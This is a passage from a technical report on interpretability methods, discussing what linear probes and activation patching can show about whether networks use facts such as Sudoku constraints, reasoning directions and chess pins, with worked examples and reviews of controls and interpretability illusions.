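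*Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting test questions that leaked into a model's training data, calls for a random-label control and the strongest classifier researchers can build from surface differences. It also cautions that a fact a linear probe fails to find may still be present in a nonlinear form or elsewhere in the network.

### What is already linear in a list of clues

It is easy to say in advance what a linear classifier could get from the raw input in Sudoku, but hard to do so for English text. The derivation below was worked out for this report and does not come from a published study.

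The 64 numbers x(r, c, d) from the three solvers' copy of the board can also stand for the clues of a 4×4 puzzle. As before, "digit d is in row r" is a sum of four of them, and the same goes for columns and boxes. Call the three sums for an empty cell R, C and B. The digit is a candidate for the cell exactly when all three are zero. None of them can be negative, so one score is enough to check this:

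s = 0.5 − (R + C + B)

The score is positive if d is a candidate and negative if it is not. In the puzzle from the first section, the digit 1 scores 0.5 for the top left corner, and the digits 2, 3 and 4 each score −0.5. For the cell to the right of the corner, the 4 counts twice because it lies in the same column and the same box, so its score is −1.5, which is still correctly negative.

Since s is a weighted sum of the clues plus a constant, 64 linear classifiers, one for each cell and digit, recover every candidate set on every legal board from the list of clues alone. The complete result of striking out digits is therefore linearly decodable even though no network has processed the list and no reasoning has taken place. The 243 facts that Kniazev and Fijalkow's probes recovered without error are also plain sums of this kind, with nine terms each.

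A naked single is different. Take the top left corner again, with clues only in row 1, column 3; row 3, column 1; and row 2, column 2. The first clue shares a row with the corner, the second a column and the third a box. No two clues share a row, column or box with each other, so any digits are legal there. The corner is a naked single if the three digits are all different. The table below shows three boards where it is a naked single and three where it isn't. We use the last column later, in a simple attempt to classify the boards.

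| Digits in the three cells | Digits ruled out in the corner | Naked single? | Number of 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | Yes | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 3 | Yes | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | Yes | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | No | 3 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | No | 0 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 3 | No | 0 |

A classifier could count the 1s and answer "yes" if the count is above 0.5. It gets five boards right and fails on 1, 1, 1. No linear classifier on the clues gets all six right. In the top three boards, each cell holds a 1 once, a 2 once and a 3 once, and the same is true of the bottom three. Any weighted sum of the clues therefore has the same total over the top three as over the bottom three. A classifier that got all six right would score the top three, which are the naked singles, above some threshold t and the bottom three at or below t. The top total would then be more than 3t and the bottom total at most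 3t, which is impossible because the totals are equal. The standard proof that a linear classifier cannot compute XOR ("exactly one of these two is true") has the same form.

The weighted sum fails because it counts three 1s three times, although they rule out only one digit. A layer of neurons can fix this by capping the count for each digit at 1. The four capped counts then add up to 3 for a naked single and 1 for the other boards in the table, so a linear probe on that layer can easily separate them.

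Linearly decoding a fact from a model matters more when the fact was not linearly decodable from the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends contrasting facts that are linearly decodable from the tokens with facts that are not. Parity, which is whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s, is a standard example of a fact that no weighted sum of the sequence recovers. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), linear probes on trained networks recovered parity with at least 99.97% accuracy, while the shuffled-label control stayed at 50%, so some component of those networks must have transformed the input nonlinearly.

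The computation that makes a fact linear need not follow a general rule. The local-rule solver could have one neuron for each of the 24 ways to put three different digits in the three cells. Adding their outputs would also give a perfect linear signal for "naked single". Given enough neurons, even a layer with random weights would separate the six boards, so the untrained network is still needed as a control. A model may also make a fact linear without having any use for it. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* discusses the possibility that language models represent XORs linearly "by accident", as a side effect of some other useful computation.

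### A direction for reasoning

Some researchers have gone beyond individual facts and looked for a linear signal of reasoning itself. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared questions that call for reasoning with questions that call for recall. GPT-4o scored each question in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, from 0 (pure recall) to 1 (pure reasoning), and the researchers split the benchmark at 0.5. They added two sets of school mathematics problems to the reasoning side, and a set of factual questions and one of Chinese humanities questions to the recall side. At each layer, they subtracted one average activation from the other:

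r = mean activation on reasoning questions − mean activation on recall questions

The activations came from the last token of the question, just before the model begins to answer. The direction r separated reasoning questions from recall questions in four families of models with seven to nine billion parameters, across subjects, formats and two languages. An activation's projection onto r also correlated with GPT-4o's scores, with rank correlations of 0.840 in LLaMA3-8B and 0.752 in Mistral-7B. Programming problems, which plausibly need both recall and reasoning, fell near the boundary.

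Hong and colleagues also intervened, adding a multiple of r to the activations on reasoning questions and subtracting one on recall questions. Accuracy on the reasoning half of MMLU-Pro rose from 29.2% to 44.7% in Gemma2-9B and from 24.2% to 33.5% in LLaMA3-8B, but only from 20.8% to 21.7% in Mistral-7B. They chose the multiple using validation questions and compared the results with the unmodified model, not with the effect of adding a random direction. They also tested 184 questions that LLaMA3-8B had answered wrongly and whose activations lay on the "wrong" side. Moving the activations to the other side made 21% of the answers correct. Because all the original answers were wrong, any intervention could only have raised accuracy or left it at zero.

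Their most relevant experiment used GSM-Symbolic, which contains 50 versions of each of 100 problem templates from the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, with the numbers and other details changed. When the researchers suppressed the direction, accuracy fell more on these variants than on the original problems, where mild suppression slightly improved it. We would expect this if the models had memorised some of the originals but had to work out the variants. The direction therefore does more than indicate the topic of the question.

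It remains unclear what the direction represents. Two sets of questions almost always differ in their average activation, so the method will return some direction for nearly any way of dividing the questions. GPT-4o assigned the scores from the questions, so a classifier trained on the text might recover much of the same information. The activations are also recorded before the model starts its answer. They could encode "this question needs a calculation", which would be useful to a model whether it then applies a general rule or recalls a familiar type of solution. Even if the direction controls how the model answers, we would not know which of these processes it triggers.

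Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, challenge the related claim that models represent different types of reasoning differently. They gave the language model Qwen3-14B 250 tasks from each of three benchmarks, one representing deduction, one induction and one abduction (finding the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. Another probe identified the benchmark with the same accuracy, which was inevitable because each type of reasoning had its own benchmark, so both sets of labels grouped the tasks identically.

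Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove the effect of format. They used regression to predict each activation from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response, and kept only the residuals, the part the regression could not predict. The probe scored about 33.5% on these residuals, where chance is 33.3%. They concluded that the separation was entirely due to format.

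That conclusion does not follow, because the probe would have dropped to chance whether or not the model represented types of reasoning. Each type came from exactly one benchmark, so regressing out the benchmark subtracts from each activation roughly the average for its own type of reasoning. Suppose one entry of the activation were a perfect signal for deduction, at 1 on every deductive task and 0 on all others. Its average would be 1 for the deductive benchmark and 0 for the other two, so after the subtraction it would be 0 everywhere. The groups then have the same average, and as in the argument about the six boards, no linear classifier can separate them.

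Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their test is conservative and may remove a genuine signal. They suggest removing only the number of options and the response length, but leave that to later work. When they kept only the two benchmarks with four options per question, the probe remained almost perfect, so the number of options cannot fully explain its performance, though subject matter and vocabulary could.

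Their steering experiment can't settle the question either. They pushed activations from one type of reasoning towards another on at most 15 tasks that the model had got wrong. The model then solved 40.0% of them, compared with 31.7% when the pushes were in random directions (p = 0.286). On 15 tasks, that difference is little more than one task.

Sahoo and colleagues show that the 100% result is no evidence for separate types of reasoning, because a model that encoded only which benchmark each question came from would give the same result. A better test needs data in which the source doesn't predict the label. Choo and colleagues did this for part of their data by writing eight requests for each scenario, one for every class. Hong and colleagues' split of MMLU-Pro partly does this, since both halves come from one benchmark with one format, but the halves still differ in subject and probably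 in how many numbers they contain.

### Why transformers favour linear encoding

A defender of linear probes can reply that a weighted sum isn't an arbitrary choice of tool, because it is how the model's own components read the residual stream. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, turn this into a theorem. They consider two places where a transformer applies a purely linear map: the step in which an attention head copies information from one position to another, and the final step from the stream to the logits. If such a map recovers a feature f from the activation h(c) in every context c, there is a fixed vector w for which

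w · h(c) = the value of f in context c

Two contexts with the same value can then differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The part of the activation that matters for the feature therefore lies in the same subspace in every context, which Saurez and colleagues call an invariant subspace. In the simplest case, this subspace is a single direction.

They also trained small transformers to divide numbers modulo 97, replacing the usual linear output step with a small nonlinear network. In one run, the model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In other runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circular pattern, as ordinary transformers tend to do in modular arithmetic, and the linear probe succeeded too. Apparently, a model with a nonlinear output step can encode information linearly but doesn't have to.

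A good reason to take linear probes more seriously than other classifiers is that the model's next component could directly use a fact that a linear probe recovers. If only a large nonlinear probe recovers the fact, the model may have to repeat most of the probe's computation to use it.

The theorem applies only if a linear map can recover the feature. It does not show which features meet that condition, or whether any component uses a given direction. Saurez and colleagues note that the theorem may not hold for features that work through the nonlinear part of attention, which sets how much weight each position receives. Neurons are another exception, because their threshold lets a layer of them find naked singles in a list of clues, which no linear probe could do from the same list.

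The argument also applies whatever mechanism the transformer uses. Suppose a transformer had stored every 4×4 board from its training data together with the next move. The final step to the logits would still be linear, so the network would have to encode "1 in the corner" in a form that a weighted sum can extract. A linear probe on the last layer would decode the move, just as it would in a network that had worked out the move by elimination.

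## What activation patching can show about use

Activation patching can test whether the Sudoku network uses the fact that column 1 contains a 2 or only encodes it. If the network uses that fact, changing how the network encodes it should change the network's move.

### One patch, step by step

A patching experiment needs two inputs that differ in the fact under test and in as little else as possible. The base input could be the 4×4 puzzle with the clues 3, 4, 2 and 1, where column 1 contains a 2 and the top left corner must be a 1. The donor input replaces that 2 with a 1. The puzzle still has exactly one solution, but the corner must now be a 2.

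The experimenter next chooses a site, such as the residual stream at one layer and position. They run the model on the donor input and save the activation at that site. Then they run it on the base input, replace the activation there with the saved one, and let the later layers run. They compare the output with that of an ordinary base run. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the residual stream, then patching smaller parts, such as single attention heads, once a sweep over the layers has located the effect.

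There are several ways to overwrite an activation. Let x be the base activation, x_donor the donor's, and w a direction of unit length:

- Replace the whole activation: x' = x_donor
- Replace only its component along w: x' = x + (w·x_donor − w·x)w
- Add a steering vector: x' = x + αw

The first version brings in everything that the donor's activation encodes at that site. The second changes only the activation's component along w, to match the donor's. Steering needs no donor because the experimenter sets the strength α. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, built a steering direction for Paris by taking a model's average activation on sentences about Paris and subtracting its average on neutral sentences.

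For a small example, suppose activations have two entries and w = (0.6, 0.8) is a direction for "column 1 contains a 1 instead of a 2". The perpendicular direction v = (0.8, −0.6) stands for everything else. The base activation is (2.2, −0.4) and the donor's is (1.2, 6.6), so w·x is 1 and w·x_donor is 6. Patching along w adds 5w, which is (3, 4), and gives (5.2, 3.6). Suppose also that the later layers turn the activation into a gap m between the logits for a 1 and a 2 in the corner:

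m = 4.4 − 1.2(w·x) + 0.4(v·x)

The network puts a 1 in the corner if m is positive and a 2 if it is negative.

| Run | Activation | m | Corner | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no patch | (2.2, −0.4) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Whole activation replaced | (1.2, 6.6) | −4 | 2 | 1 |
| Patched along w | (5.2, 3.6) | −2 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Patched along v | (−1.8, 2.6) | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Steered along w, α = 10 | (8.2, 7.6) | −8 | 2 | 1.5 |

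The last column shows how much of the difference between the two ordinary runs the patch reproduces:

recovery = (m_patched − m_base) / (m_donor − m_base)

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) uses the same ratio and treats values outside 0 to 1 as informative. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) clips them to that range, which makes confidence intervals easier to calculate. Clipping would hide the steered run's unusual result, a gap twice as large as on any board in the example.

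### Restoring, destroying and editing

An experimenter can patch in either direction. In what Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, the experimenter copies an activation from a clean run, where the model behaves as expected, into a run on a corrupted input, where it does not. If the behaviour returns, the activation was sufficient to restore it in that run. In noising, the experimenter copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run. If the behaviour breaks, the clean activation was necessary for it in that run.

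Noising and denoising can give different results on the same network. In the original puzzle, the corner is a 1 because its row has a 3, its column a 2 and its box a 4. On a corrupted board without those clues, restoring any one of the three facts does not bring the 1 back, so denoising them one at a time would show no effect. But noising any one of them in the clean run means 1 is no longer the only candidate. If two attention heads each deliver the 3 and either is enough, noising one head has no effect, while denoising either one restores the fact.

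Ablation removes information by setting a component to zero or to its average, so it needs no donor. The result depends on what zero represents. In the numerical example, removing the component along w raises m on the base board from 4 to 5.2, and the network still correctly puts a 1 in the corner. On the donor board, the same ablation raises m from −4 to 3.2, so the network wrongly puts a 1 there too. A researcher who tried only the base board would conclude that the network doesn't use the direction.

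*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a general version of this for an idealised model in which several components add to a score. Patching a component changes the score in proportion to the difference between its donor and base values. Ablating it removes its contribution to the score in the base run, which need not be related to that difference. In the proof's example, the base score is 1 below the threshold and any single patch adds 1.5, so each patch flips the output, but no single ablation does. A failed ablation is therefore weak evidence against a successful patch. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most cases, partly because the choice of inputs controls which information changes, and partly because patching tends to keep activations closer to those the model normally produces.

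Editing an activation to represent a combination of facts that was never in the input is a stricter test than copying in a whole activation. A copied activation is expected to produce the donor input's own output, so a patch that carried over the donor's finished answer would pass. An edit along a direction can create a combination of facts that neither input had, and in a game such as Othello, the rules determine the correct output. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) compares a model's predictions after such edits with the correct moves for the edited Othello board. Random damage to the activation would be unlikely to produce exactly those moves.

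Success in this test is good evidence that the output can depend on the fact in the way the concept predicts. It doesn't show whether the model uses elimination or local rules, and the edit may work through a pathway that is dormant in ordinary runs.

### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels. Association concerns whether two things go together, intervention concerns what happens when someone changes one of them, and a counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply these levels to interpretability in *Position* and argue that evidence at one level does not justify claims at the next.

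The main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. Suppose a researcher can predict refusal from the activation h at some layer, so that p(refusal | h) differs from p(refusal). This association shows that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both h and refusal.

In an intervention, the researcher sets the activation to a chosen value h̃ and measures p(refusal | do(h := h̃)), where "do" marks a value the researcher set rather than observed. If the refusal rate changes, intervening at this layer affects refusal under the tested conditions. This does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

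When a jailbreak has worked on a particular prompt, the counterfactual question is which change to the activation would have made the model refuse. The answer applies to that forward pass, and a researcher also needs a causal model to extend it to other inputs.

Joshi and colleagues place patching at the level of intervention and regard most counterfactual claims about language models as currently unverifiable. That seems too pessimistic for some questions because, as Asiaee notes, a network's output is fixed once the input and the intervention are fixed. A researcher can therefore rerun the jailbroken prompt with a different activation and see what the model does. It is harder to find out what the model would have done if it had classified the request as harmful, because the researcher must know which change to the activation would alter that classification and nothing else. Joshi and colleagues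 leave open when patching coincides with a proper counterfactual.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Roughly half could be read as stronger than the method supported, often because the papers described patching results with words like "encodes" or "the circuit". The researchers judged the strength of claims partly by their verbs, and they acknowledge that some of these verbs may just be conventions of the field. Even so, a claim like "the model uses the constraint" needs a specified intervention and change in the output.

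### Did the patch carry the fact or the answer?

The Sudoku donor is flawed because it differs from the base in the correct move as well as in the digit in column 1. Near the end of the network, a patch might transfer only the move "2 in the corner" and still look like a successful test of the constraint.

Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, found a way to separate the two. They gave language models the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", with eight examples and a new number. The base prompt had a number above 5, so the answer was "dog". Some donor prompts swapped the labels, with "cat" for numbers above 5 and "dog" otherwise. The table shows what the base run should output after each patch.

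| Donor's rule | Above 5? | Donor's answer | Output if the patch carries the condition | Output if it carries the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped | Yes | cat | dog | cat |
| Swapped | No | dog | cat | dog |

An experiment with only the first donor could not separate the effect of the condition from the effect of the answer. For the other two donors, these two explanations predict opposite results. In Gemma-3-4B, the effects of patches at layers 20 to 22 followed the condition. The swapped "yes" donor did not change the answer, and the swapped "no" donor changed it in 97% to 100% of cases. One layer later the pattern reversed, with the swapped "yes" donor changing the answer in 99% of cases and the swapped "no" donor in 0%. The condition-following stage passed a strict test in 17 of 18 combinations of three models and six languages, and the one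 failure was marginal.

The effect of a patch depends on its position in the text as well as its layer. Patches at the number had their largest effect at layers 14 and 15 and no effect by layer 20, by which point the model had moved the relevant information to the last token. A researcher who patched only the number at layer 20 would have wrongly concluded that the model ignores it.

### What else could explain the effect

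Even with a well-chosen donor, any disturbance of similar size might have the same effect. The standard control is a random direction of equal length. Thavarasa and Sukumar measured a recovery of 0.67 along their learned direction for the condition and 0.03 along a random one.

However, a random direction is a weak baseline. In a space of n dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a component of about 1/√n along any fixed direction. For the 576 entries of the 9×9 Sudoku network, that is 1/24, so a random push typically moves the activations only slightly along any given direction the network uses. Random directions can still have effects. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model towards or away from social events in stories, and one random direction reduced such events by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at twice that strength. The chosen direction still had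 clear effects relative to the random one, but testing a single random vector gives little information about the range of effects that other vectors might have.

A control is stronger when it shares more properties with the real direction. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared its steering vectors with random vectors of equal length, vectors computed from the same examples with shuffled labels, and vectors that disrupted unrelated outputs by the same amount. The steering vectors produced a mean gain of 0.124 in the intended behaviour, while all three kinds of control produced gains near zero. This is convincing evidence that the effect depends on the direction, but it doesn't show that this is the only direction that works or the one the model normally relies on.

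A placebo direction is a control that represents a real concept other than the one being tested. For "column 1 contains a 1", a placebo might be "column 1 is nearly full". If patching the placebo at equal strength changes the output just as much, the effect isn't specific to the constraint, even if both directions have much larger effects than random ones.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) shows why it matters to compare a steering vector with other structured directions as well as random ones. In a Llama model, the steering vector for a target task had a normalised effect of 0.82, compared with −0.03 for another task's vector and −0.32 for a random one. In a Qwen model, a random direction scored 0.18, but the direction of the prompt's own natural change towards the target task scored 0.61 after the researchers stretched it to the length of the steering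 vector. So in Qwen, a structured direction other than the steering vector also had a large effect.

These steering vectors were also much longer than the models' natural activation changes. Shrinking them to natural size reduced their effects to 0.01 in Qwen and 0.02 in Llama. Steering with a large vector can show that a direction is useful for controlling a model without showing that the model normally uses that direction.

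Comparing directions at equal strength therefore requires deciding what equal means. Wu and colleagues express the strength c as a fraction of the length ‖x‖ of the model's activation, so that

x' = x + c‖x‖w

When they used raw vectors and a fixed multiplier, steering seemed to work better in larger Qwen3 models. But the length of the added vector ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's length, with no clear relation to model size. After they corrected the units and chose the layer and strength on held-out concepts, steering still worked at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but there was no significant trend with size. A moderate trend is still consistent with their data.

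Researchers should also check that patching changes the intended output. For the Paris direction, Wu and colleagues required the words for Paris to become more likely relative to those for Tokyo, the Tokyo direction to do the opposite, and random directions to do neither. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) varied the donor, the input that supplies the patched activations. Patching activations from a conflict-free version of a test item into a version with a conflict gave recovery close to 1 or higher in every model. When the donors were other items, mean recovery was negative. The repair therefore needed information specific to that item, and a general "no conflict" signal would not have been enough.

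For constraints, the most useful negative cases are those where the constraint does not apply. A patch that encodes a 1 in column 1 should lower the score for another 1 in that column but not for 1s elsewhere, unless they depend on the encoded 1 through another group. If the patch lowers the score for 1s across the grid, it may just have made the model less likely to write 1s. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) includes this kind of control for everyday constraints, using matching scenarios that lack the constraint.

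### How the measure changes the conclusion

Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer to measure a patch's effect by the difference between two logits, because each layer adds to the residual stream and each logit is almost a weighted sum of the stream's entries. Probabilities distort the size of an effect. Adding 2 to a logit raises a probability of 0.2% to about 1.5%, but one of 30% to about 76%. Accuracy misses any effect too small to change the top answer, and can make the component that finally changes it look solely responsible.

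A logit difference can improve even when a patch merely damages the model. Suppose the gap is −4 in the corrupted run and +4 in the clean run. A patch that wiped out every preference would leave a gap of 0, which counts as a recovery of 0.5. To guard against this, Thavarasa and Sukumar counted a changed answer only if the two permitted words still had a combined probability of at least 0.30. Under that rule, replacing the activation with a random vector appeared to flip the answer only about 2% of the time.

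With more than two possible outputs, researchers have further choices. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studied a model that had to pick one of ten confidence classes, such as "highly likely" for 0.8 to 0.9. One measure was the logit of the original class minus the average logit of the other nine:

Δ = z_original − (1/9) Σ z_other

Another measure was the share of trials in which the top-scoring class changed. A shift to a neighbouring class counts the same as a shift from one end of the scale to the other, and a large drop in confidence doesn't count at all if the top class stays the same.

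Any average also depends on which inputs and interventions it covers. Asiaee proposes stating both in advance and reporting a confidence interval. Under the simplest bound in that paper, estimating mean recovery to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 independent tests. The bound assumes that the researcher fixes the number of tests beforehand. A researcher who checks the results along the way and stops when they look good needs a wider interval.

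### Pins in a chess transformer

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* examines these issues together in a 270-million-parameter chess transformer that Anian Ruoss and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model is "searchless", meaning it picks moves without exploring lines of play. It outputs a distribution over score buckets, each covering a range of winning chances, and recommends the move with the best score.

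A piece is in an absolute pin when it stands between its own king and an enemy rook, bishop or queen and can't leave that line without exposing the king. Suppose White's king is on e1, a black rook is on e8, and White has a knight on e4, e5, both or neither, with nothing else on the file. If there is exactly one knight, it is pinned. If there are two, each can move because the other still shields the king, and if there are none, there is nothing to pin. This is the XOR pattern again, so no linear classifier on a plain list of pieces and squares can get all four positions right.

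The study's linear probe identified pins much better than that piece-list baseline (a bitboard) and outperformed the untrained-network and random-label controls. These results don't show whether the trained network uses pin status when it evaluates a position.

To test this, the researchers defined the pin direction as the difference between average activations with and without a pin, and patched along it. The model's predicted values changed, often by enough to put them in a different bucket. This isn't clear evidence that the model uses pins, because a placebo direction had a larger effect at equal magnitude. The placebo direction was for a broader concept, geometric alignment between a king and an enemy rook, bishop or queen, which occurs in every absolute pin but also in positions without one.

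The placebo direction was nearly orthogonal to the pin direction, so their overlap does not explain why the placebo worked. If their cosine were 0.05, for instance, a push of 10 units along the placebo would move the activation only 0.5 units along the pin direction. The network must therefore respond to something else in the placebo. It may evaluate danger to the king from lines of attack in general, or its value output may be sensitive to many structured directions at that layer. In either case, the change in value does not show that the network uses pins specifically.

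It doesn't show that the model ignores them either, because a model could use both concepts and give more weight to the broader one. Pushes of equal size are also an imperfect match. If alignment normally moves activations less than pins do, the same push would be a more extreme change for the placebo. Scaling each push to its direction's natural range would help to settle this.

The size of the effect also depended on the measure. Patching changed the predicted bucket much more often than the recommended move, which rarely changed. Suppose three moves have winning chances of 62%, 55% and 41%, and each bucket covers ten percentage points. A patch that lowers every score by 8 points gives 54%, 47% and 33%. All three buckets change, but the first move is still best. Reporting only bucket changes would have made patching appear to influence the model's play far more than it did.

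The model may use the pin even if its recommended move stays the same, because the best move often has nothing to do with the pinned piece. A sharper test would use positions where the best move moves a piece off a line, and edit the activations to encode a pin on that piece along that line. If the model uses the pin, that move's score should fall relative to the others. A shift in all the scores would suggest a general change in how the model evaluates the position.

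Finally, the probe worked best at one layer and patching had its largest effect at another, both in the 270-million-parameter model and in a 9-million-parameter version. These results can be consistent, because a fact can remain readable in the residual stream after the last component that uses it, while an earlier patch can affect more of the later layers. Still, the layer where the probe works best may not be the right place to test use, and a strong patching effect at another layer may come from changing something other than what the probe read.

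In another chess case, *fork around and find out part 3 interpreting the knight* revises the same team's earlier claim, based on causal evidence, that an attention head in the transformer Maia-3 is a "fork detector". A fork is a move that attacks two pieces at once. Deliberately constructed tests showed that the head mainly suppresses pointless knight moves. A knight move that forks two pieces is rarely pointless, so the two descriptions agree on many ordinary positions. Distinguishing them requires testing quiet knight moves and single threats as well as forks.

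## Why a successful patch does not identify the mechanism

Even if a patch on the Sudoku network changes the output as the concept predicts and passes every control described so far, the researcher still doesn't know whether the unedited network gets its answer the same way. The patch may have worked through a pathway that the network doesn't use in ordinary runs, or the researcher may have missed an effect that two sites produce only together. Several incompatible mechanisms may also fit the same results, and almost any mechanism will fit if the researcher can freely choose how to translate activations into concepts.

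### A route that ordinary runs leave idle

Take a layer that contains two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The number x₁ carries a concept, with +1 for yes and −1 for no, but nothing later in the network reads it. The number x₂ is 0 on every input, although the output would respond if it ever changed. The network's real signal is a third number, x₃, which also carries the concept and travels around the layer. The output is

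y = 2x₂ + x₃

so in ordinary runs it always equals the concept. An experimenter now patches the layer along w = (1, 1)/√2, from a donor where the concept is +1 into a base run where it is −1. The component along w is 1/√2 in the donor and −1/√2 in the base. The difference is √2, and adding √2 times w adds (1, 1) to the layer.

| Patch in the base run | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
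| x₁ and x₂ replaced whole | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Along w | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Replacing both numbers with the donor's values leaves the output unchanged, yet patching along w produces exactly the donor's output. The patch works by switching on x₂, which overrides the −1 that x₃ still holds. A researcher who tried only the patch along w would wrongly conclude that this layer carries the concept to the output.

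Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They call the x₁ part of the direction causally disconnected, because changing it doesn't affect the output, and the x₂ part dormant, because it hardly varies on real inputs. Patching along the sum uses the variation in x₁ to activate x₂. A random direction in a large layer would rarely combine two such parts, so comparing w with random directions would make w look more convincing.

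Real networks can contain such directions. Each MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has 3,072 neurons, while the residual stream has only 768 dimensions. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity therefore cannot affect the stream. The layer's output weights can usually write in any direction in the stream, including ones the layer never uses. Makelov and colleagues expect the problem wherever an idle MLP layer sits between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

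One case comes from indirect object identification, a well-studied task. The model reads a prompt such as "When Ann and Tom sat down to eat, Tom passed the salt to" and should continue with "Ann". Earlier work traced this behaviour to attention heads. S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which of the two name positions to ignore, and Name Mover heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to attend to the other name and copy it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads and contributes little.

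Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction step by step until patching along it has the desired effect on the output. They wanted the model to answer as if the names had appeared in the donor's order. They measured the percentage of the logit gap between the right and wrong names that each patch removed. At 100% the gap is gone, and above that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

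| What the patch replaced | Gap removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Best direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

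The MLP direction behaves like w in the small example. Patching it removes almost half of the gap, while patching the whole layer slightly widens the gap, and most of the direction's effect depends on a part that cannot reach the output by itself. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, so a direction like this can exist whatever the layer has learned. The longer version of the paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), calls this an illusion because patching the component and patching a direction inside it lead to conflicting interpretations. It also mentions cases where whole components cancel each other's effects. Because of such cancellation, patching a large unit can do nothing even though parts of that unit matter.

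The residual-stream direction is a success case because it keeps nearly all its effect without the disconnected part, and the S-Inhibition heads write to it. A second direction, which the researchers derived from the Name Movers' attention, also removed the gap (111.5%). The residual stream is also a safer place to patch because no earlier component can send the signal around the patched site there. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching there, then checking which components write to the direction and which read it.

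They saw the illusion again in factual recall, using 40 pairs of facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching along a direction in a single MLP layer could make the model assign one landmark the other's city, but the effect disappeared without the disconnected part. They also proved that each such patch changes the layer's output at the patched token in the same way as some small permanent edit to the layer's weights. This may explain why researchers had been able to edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

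In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and treat the findings as facts about how networks distribute information. Atticus Geiger is also an author of the Makelov et al. paper. The reply's main technical objection is to the test that removes the disconnected part of a direction. In the small example, suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ all belong to one layer. The obvious direction for the concept is (0, 0, 1), which changes only x₃. The part of it that can affect y is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that vector moves the output from −1 to −0.6 instead of +1. Only 20% of the effect survives, so the direction fails the test even though both sides consider it genuine.

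The 20% figure depends on the vector's length. When the vector is scaled to unit length, as the usual patching formula requires, it produces the full effect. But the corresponding part of the suspect direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, then produces the full effect too. The test distinguishes the two directions only if the researcher treats x₁ and x₂ as one component and x₃ as another, and that division needs separate evidence. In GPT-2, that evidence came from the earlier work on the attention heads.

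Wu and colleagues also think the real examples are weak. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers. They interpret this as a failed search because they had seen about 85% in a study of another model. They also object that the logit gap can halve without changing the answer. In the factual-recall experiment, each direction was fitted to one pair of facts and evaluated on that same pair, so it may have learned only to return the donor's answer. These are good reasons to doubt that a well-run search would often go wrong, but they don't change the arithmetic of the small example. The two papers agree about the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues' own search matched the predicted answer about 70% of the time.

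How much the remaining disagreement matters depends on the purpose of the patch. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), notes that a feature can remain useful for control even when the account of its mechanism fails. But the claim that the Sudoku network uses "column 1 contains a 2" is about ordinary, unpatched runs, so a direction that works only by activating a normally inactive pathway does not support it.

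### What two components do only together

Some effects appear only when researchers change several components at once. Wu and colleagues found that patching a name-order direction in any single attention head in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small never produced the predicted answer. Patching the two most important heads together did so less than 20% of the time, and patching the layer's combined attention output did so about 48% of the time. The heads could have small, independent effects that add up, or the effect of one head could depend on the others. Researchers cannot detect such dependence by patching heads one at a time.

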